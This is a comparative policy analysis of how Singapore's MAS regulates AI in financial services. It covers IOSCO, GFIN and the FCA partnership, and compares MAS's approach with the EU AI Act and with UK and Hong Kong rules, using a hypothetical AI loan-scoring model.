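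XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) lists the concerns behind the toolkit as transparency, governance, disclosure, dependence on third parties and models too opaque to inspect. A supervisor visiting a broker that gives AI-generated investment advice might therefore ask who approved the system, what clients know about it, and how the broker would cope if the supplier withdrew the model. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) notes that the toolkit also covers monitoring concentration among AI providers.

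IOSCO's toolkit is non-binding and is meant to complement national frameworks. MAS could use it to check firms against its own Guidelines, and a regulator with no AI guidance could use it under general rules on governance and investor protection. IOSCO then turned to firms' practices in governance, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. Its survey closed on 26 June 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). The survey gave firms supervised by MAS another way to show Singaporean practice to foreign regulators, though firms elsewhere had the same opportunity.

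### GFIN

MAS was one of the small group of authorities that proposed GFIN in 2018, and it helped launch the network formally in January 2019. GFIN then had 29 members. MAS was among the 17 that offered cross-border trials, in which a firm could test a product in several countries at once, according to National Law Review's *Global Financial Innovation Network launch*. The trials were for financial technology in general, and products did not have to use AI to qualify.

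The FCA has been more prominent in GFIN than MAS has. Its head of innovation, Colin Payne, chairs the network, which now has more than 90 member regulators, according to a speaker's biography in GFTN's *Insights To Impact*. GFTN, the Global Finance & Technology Network, is a separate organisation that MAS set up in 2024. Because the initials are similar, readers can easily confuse the two and credit MAS with GFIN's work.

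The FCA also co-led GFIN's main work on AI, with the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA). They held roundtables in July and October 2024 and published a report on consumer-facing AI in January 2025. More than 40 other regulators, firms and innovators took part, according to DFSA (2025). MAS may have been one of them, but it did not lead the project. Radmore's *Report on consumer-facing AI in financial services* notes that the GFIN report's survey of regulators' work on AI covered the UK, Dubai, India, Canada and Israel. The survey would have been an obvious place to include FEAT or Veritas if MAS had been using GFIN to promote its approach.

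The report covered automated investment advice, personalised products and financial education. Participants thought AI could make advice cheaper and available at any hour, but consumers wanted to know how an automated adviser reached its recommendations. An adviser also has to judge whether an investment suits a customer who may be temporarily vulnerable, for example after a bereavement. Many respondents wanted a person to stay involved. Participants thought AI could help explain finance to people who know little about it, although those people are the least likely to notice mistakes in the explanation.

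The report found that rules based on outcomes, which do not single out a technology, can give firms clarity without stifling innovation. This fits MAS's views, but also those of the FCA, which co-led the report. GFIN offered its findings as shared knowledge, not regulatory guidance. Participants proposed a permanent AI working group, possibly with members from outside GFIN, and the network said it would consider the idea, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Financial Innovation Network report on use of consumer-facing AI* (2025). The DFSA also mentioned a possible global AI sandbox, where firms could test systems while several regulators observe.

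### The partnership with the FCA

MAS and the FCA announced their partnership at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 12 November 2025. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *UK-Singapore Strategic Partnership*, they planned to test AI solutions jointly, share regulatory perspectives, discuss responsible AI and hold events to showcase good examples. Fintech News Singapore reported that the partnership builds on MAS's PathFin.ai, through which financial firms share knowledge about AI and find suitable products, and the FCA's AI Spotlight, where firms show how they use AI. Firms that want to appear at a joint event apply through AI Spotlight and explain how their product supports safe and responsible innovation in both markets.

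The purpose is partly commercial. The FCA said the arrangement would help innovative firms scale and operate across both markets, and presented it as part of its commitment to economic growth. It also said it would post a financial services attaché to the British High Commission in Singapore, its first presence there. An attaché gives the two regulators a regular point of contact, which may matter more over time than the events.

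The announced terms do not commit either regulator to change its rules or accept the other's approval of an AI system. A British firm that did well in a joint test would still have to meet MAS's expectations when it sold its product to a bank in Singapore. But the partnership could influence regulation if the tests exposed a weakness that both authorities then dealt with in the same way.

MAS published its draft Guidelines on 13 November 2025, the day after the partnership's announcement, so cooperation under it cannot have shaped the draft. It could have affected the final version 11 months later. The FCA was already working with the HKMA on Noor by August 2025, so Singapore is not its only Asian partner on AI.

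Most of MAS's other bilateral agreements on financial technology cover several subjects, of which AI is at most one. The FCA and MAS also work together on Project Guardian, but that project concerns the tokenisation of assets.

At the next FinTech Festival, in November 2026, the main AI announcements were domestic. Gan's three National AI Missions cover safe agentic transactions, the prevention of financial crime, and lending to small and medium-sized businesses. MAS and the Future of Finance Institute announced initiatives to support them (MAS (2026)). There is no record of a new bilateral agreement on AI from that festival. The missions may create a need for one, because an AI agent in Singapore that pays a supplier in London will come under two regulators, and the payment may be finished before either can intervene.

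## How does MAS's approach compare with those of the EU, the UK and Hong Kong?

Only the EU has a law that deals directly with AI in lending. The UK applies financial rules that it wrote for other purposes, while Hong Kong and Singapore rely on AI guidance that is not law. To see the differences, suppose a bank buys an AI model from a software company to decide on personal loans. The model scores each applicant, and the bank automatically refuses anyone below a cut-off.

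| | EU | UK | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | AI Act | Consumer Duty, senior managers regime, model risk principles | Two 2019 circulars on AI, plus a 2024 circular if the model is generative | MAS Guidelines |
| Force | Law | Binding rules, plus supervisory expectations on model risk | Guidance | Guidance |
| Who supervises the bank | Usually the national financial supervisor | FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority | HKMA | MAS |
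| On a breach | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Fines with no fixed cap, compensation, action against a senior manager | Supervisory pressure, possibly conditions on the bank's licence | A worse risk assessment |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | Already applies | Already applies | October 2027 and October 2028 |

A bank that launched the model today would therefore face the older British and Hong Kong texts, but neither of the newer ones.

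### The EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate "the creditworthiness of natural persons" or set their credit score, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that banks have paid close attention to this entry. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the Act is concerned with services that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. The safety of banks has little to do with why credit scoring is included. Someone with a poor credit score may struggle to rent a flat or get a phone contract, and a model trained on past lending can repeat past discrimination.

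The entry does not cover lending to companies or AI that detects financial fraud. If the bank ran a second model to spot forged payslips, the high-risk duties would not normally apply to it. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only minor work, such as narrow procedural tasks, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. The loan model would not qualify for that exemption because it profiles individuals, and a listed system that does so always counts as high-risk.

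A firm's duties under the amended Act depend on its role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definitions. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider's duties apply to any company that sells the model in the EU, even one based in Singapore.

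The software company must do most of the work before launch. It must manage the model's risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test accuracy and security. It then checks for itself that the system complies with the Act, since credit scoring does not need an outside certifier, and registers the system in an EU database.

The bank has fewer duties than the model's provider. Before first using the model, it must assess the impact on fundamental rights, setting out whom the model could harm and what the bank would do about it. After launch, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model, monitor it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the model. A refused applicant can ask the bank to explain AI's role in the decision. If the bank puts its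 own brand on the model or substantially modifies it, it also takes on the provider's duties.

Banks already follow strict rules on credit models, and DLA Piper describes reconciling the Act with those rules as a key challenge for the sector. The Act reduces some of the overlap. A bank that meets its governance duties under financial services law also meets the Act's duty to monitor the model, and it can keep the logs with its existing records. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions, though banks must still write the impact assessment.

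Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a bank with a turnover of €10 billion. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards that firms need to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Models lawfully on the market before the new deadline face no additional obligations until their design changes significantly, so a supplier that launches the loan model in November 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards.

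### The UK

The UK has no AI rulebook for finance. The FCA regulates how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks. Both apply their existing rules to AI.

Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, the bank must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Before launching the loan model, the bank would have to consider whether it might treat some groups of applicants badly, and whether they could understand a refusal. Separate FCA lending rules require the bank to check that a borrower can afford the repayments.

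The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have approval to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Under the principles, a bank lists a loan model in an inventory, ranks it by materiality and complexity, has people independent of its developers validate it, and monitors its performance after launch. Buying the model from someone else does not excuse weak validation. Under the senior managers regime, the regulators can also act against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

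UK data protection law lets applicants refused by a bank contest the decision and ask for human intervention if it was significant and made entirely by automated means. They can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation.

What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when an executive relies on a model that the bank did not build. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 46% of responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical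 guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems. It also called for stress tests based on AI scenarios.

In its first response, the FCA welcomed the attention to AI and said it would review the report. It had previously argued against AI-specific rules because the technology changes quickly. The Bank replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and strengthen the system's resilience. Neither addressed the committee's main complaint that firms could not tell how the existing rules applied. The guidance the committee wanted would resemble the draft MAS had published two months earlier, though MPs could have seen the need for it without Singapore's example.

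### Hong Kong

The HKMA issued two AI circulars to banks in November 2019. The first contains 12 high-level principles, which begin by making the board and senior management accountable for what AI applications do. Before launching the loan model, the bank would need enough expertise to manage it, good data, an appropriate level of explainability, rigorous validation, an audit trail and proper oversight of the supplier. After launch, the bank would review the model periodically and keep a contingency plan in case it failed.

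Under the second circular, which concerns customers, the bank should tell applicants that it uses the technology and give them a way to make enquiries and ask for a review of a decision. In August 2024 the HKMA extended this guidance to generative AI. A bank should keep a person involved in the early stages of any generative AI service for customers, and where practicable let customers opt out or request human intervention. The 2024 circular would cover a chatbot that interviewed applicants and explained refusals, but not a conventional scoring model.

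The HKMA enforces these circulars through ordinary supervision and can restrict a bank it considers imprudently run. The circulars themselves carry no fines.

The HKMA also has a sandbox for generative AI, announced in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Banks get computing power and supervisory feedback while they test systems under controlled conditions. The second group, announced in October 2025, included 27 uses of AI from 20 banks, several of which used one AI system to check another or to defend against AI-generated fraud. A bank unsure how the HKMA would view an unusual system can ask before launching it, which partly makes up for the brevity of the circulars.

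### Singapore

MAS's draft Guidelines are closer to the PRA's principles than to the AI Act. As Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes them, the bank would rate the loan model before and after applying controls. It would define a fair outcome, set the level of explainability according to how much the final decision relied on the model, and arrange an independent review before launch. After launch, it would monitor the model, control changes to it and eventually retire it.

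The Guidelines differ most from the AI Act in their treatment of the software supplier. In the EU, the supplier has its own legal duty to document the model and give the bank instructions for using it. MAS places no such duty on the supplier, so the bank has to negotiate for the information. Under the draft, if the supplier disclosed too little, the bank would do extra testing. A Singaporean bank may well benefit from the EU's rules, because a supplier that has already written documentation for European customers can easily give it to others.

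A breach carries no fine, but in *From principles to practice*, Hogan Lovells expects MAS to be more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections and thematic reviews.

### What ASIFMA wanted MAS to change

Although it backed MAS's aims, ASIFMA asked for many changes to the draft, chiefly to its scope and to the rating of AI uses.

Most of ASIFMA's members did not want complexity to be a main factor in the rating. They argued that a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complicated internal tool may do little harm, and that complexity will be a poor guide as the technology develops. They have a point, since a basic scorecard could wrongly refuse thousands of borrowers. But if two loan models have the same impact, the one that is harder to understand probably needs more testing. ASIFMA accepted complexity as a secondary factor, so the two sides were closer than the objection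 suggests.

ASIFMA wanted the Guidelines to concentrate on AI that a firm buys directly. Almost every service provider will soon use some AI, and a bank can hardly assess the materiality of a tool that its law firm uses to search contracts. ASIFMA also thought suppliers should remain accountable for what they control. This is reasonable in principle, but exempting the bank could leave nobody answerable to MAS for the parts of the system that suppliers control.

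International groups that run AI centrally asked to use existing committees instead of creating one for AI, to keep their inventories at regional or global level, and to appoint a responsible officer outside Singapore. For low-risk uses, they wanted shorter inventory entries and lighter testing. These changes would save money but could leave MAS with fewer contacts in Singapore who know how a model works.

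ASIFMA did not object to the 12-month transition if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it suggested a longer or phased timetable. It also asked for more guidance on systems with several AI agents. MAS later released the MindForge toolkit, phased in the Guidelines and promised a consultation on agents. Other respondents may have asked for the same things, so these steps cannot be attributed to ASIFMA alone.

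### The case for MAS's approach

Guidelines are easier to change than laws. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. According to Cooley, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. Banks spent eight months unsure which deadline to prepare for. MAS changed its timetable by putting different dates in the final text. The process was still not especially quick, as almost 11 months passed between the draft and the final version.

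The Guidelines also cover more of a bank's activities. The AI Act classes a bank's model for personal loans as high-risk, but not its model for lending to small companies, even if the second could lose the bank far more money. MAS expects the bank to assess the risk of both models and set controls to match. This broader scope suits MAS because it is responsible for the stability of banks as well as their treatment of customers.

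MAS has a single text for all sectors, so a company that owns a bank, an insurer and a fund manager can use one method across all three in Singapore. In Hong Kong, the Securities and Futures Commission issued its own circular on generative AI language models in November 2024, three months after the HKMA's.

In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the draft Guidelines generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but noted their detailed controls and expected them to require major compliance work. Proportionality reduces that work far more for small firms than for large banks.

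### The case against it

Firms have less certainty about what will satisfy the supervisor. ASIFMA's response is good evidence of this, because much of it consists of questions. ASIFMA asked when a business process is "materially dependent" on AI, how much disclosure from a supplier is inadequate, and which systems need a switch that shuts them off immediately. Its members also wanted a definition of "protected attributes" in Singapore. British banks can look up the protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010, but Singapore has no general statute of that kind covering lending.

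The industry wants MAS to leave some questions open, though. ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify "materially dependent" but warned against thresholds that would restrict firms' judgement. Its members were divided over an official template for the inventory, which some feared would become compulsory. Legislation has also left European firms with some uncertainty. In May 2026, the Commission was still consulting on how to classify high-risk systems.

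A borrower refused a loan by an automated system has weaker protection in Singapore than in the EU. EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions, and the new consumer credit directive adds a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically. Singapore's data protection law gives no general right to human review, and only the voluntary FEAT principles provide for any review. If a bank ignored FEAT, MAS could rate the bank lower, but the applicant would have no claim under FEAT.

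MAS's approach also depends heavily on its own judgement. An inspector decides whether a bank's testing was proportionate, and risk assessments stay largely private between MAS and the bank. This can work well when supervisors are skilled and consistent, but outsiders can't easily check whether they are. With a published fine, other firms can at least learn what the bank did wrong. The UK has some of the same weakness because its Consumer Duty also leaves much to judgement, but British customers can take complaints to an ombudsman independent of the bank and the FCA.

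### Who cites whom?

There is little direct evidence that the EU, the UK or Hong Kong borrowed from MAS. The EU's AI Act does not mention MAS or FEAT. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, and ASIFMA urged MAS to align with the OECD definition too. If MAS and the EU end up using the same definition, the most likely reason will be that both followed the OECD.

One European text, the Dutch central bank's AI principles for finance, resembles FEAT. The bank published them in July 2019, eight months after FEAT, under the acronym SAFEST, which stands for soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. These include all four FEAT words, but dozens of AI ethics documents used the same words at the time, so the resemblance at most suggests that FEAT influenced the Dutch principles.

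Hong Kong's consumer circular came a year after FEAT, and both provide for customers to ask for a review of a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is an obvious common source here too, since it had given people a similar right in May 2018. ASIFMA held up Hong Kong as an example for MAS, praising it for judging AI by its overall risk rather than by fixed categories.

India has acknowledged MAS's work more clearly. The Reserve Bank of India appointed a committee to design a framework for responsible AI, and the committee's August 2025 report included FEAT in its survey of foreign initiatives. However, the committee's own seven guiding principles follow a different scheme.

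MAS also seems to have borrowed from other regulators. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, MAS's draft defines a model as a method or approach that "converts assumptions and input data into outputs such as estimates". The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance defined a model as a method, system or approach that uses theories and assumptions "to process input data into quantitative estimates". MAS broadened the outputs to include decisions and recommendations, but its wording is much closer to the Federal Reserve's than to the AI Act's. The PRA's practice of ranking models by materiality and complexity also predates MAS's proposed rating by more than two years.
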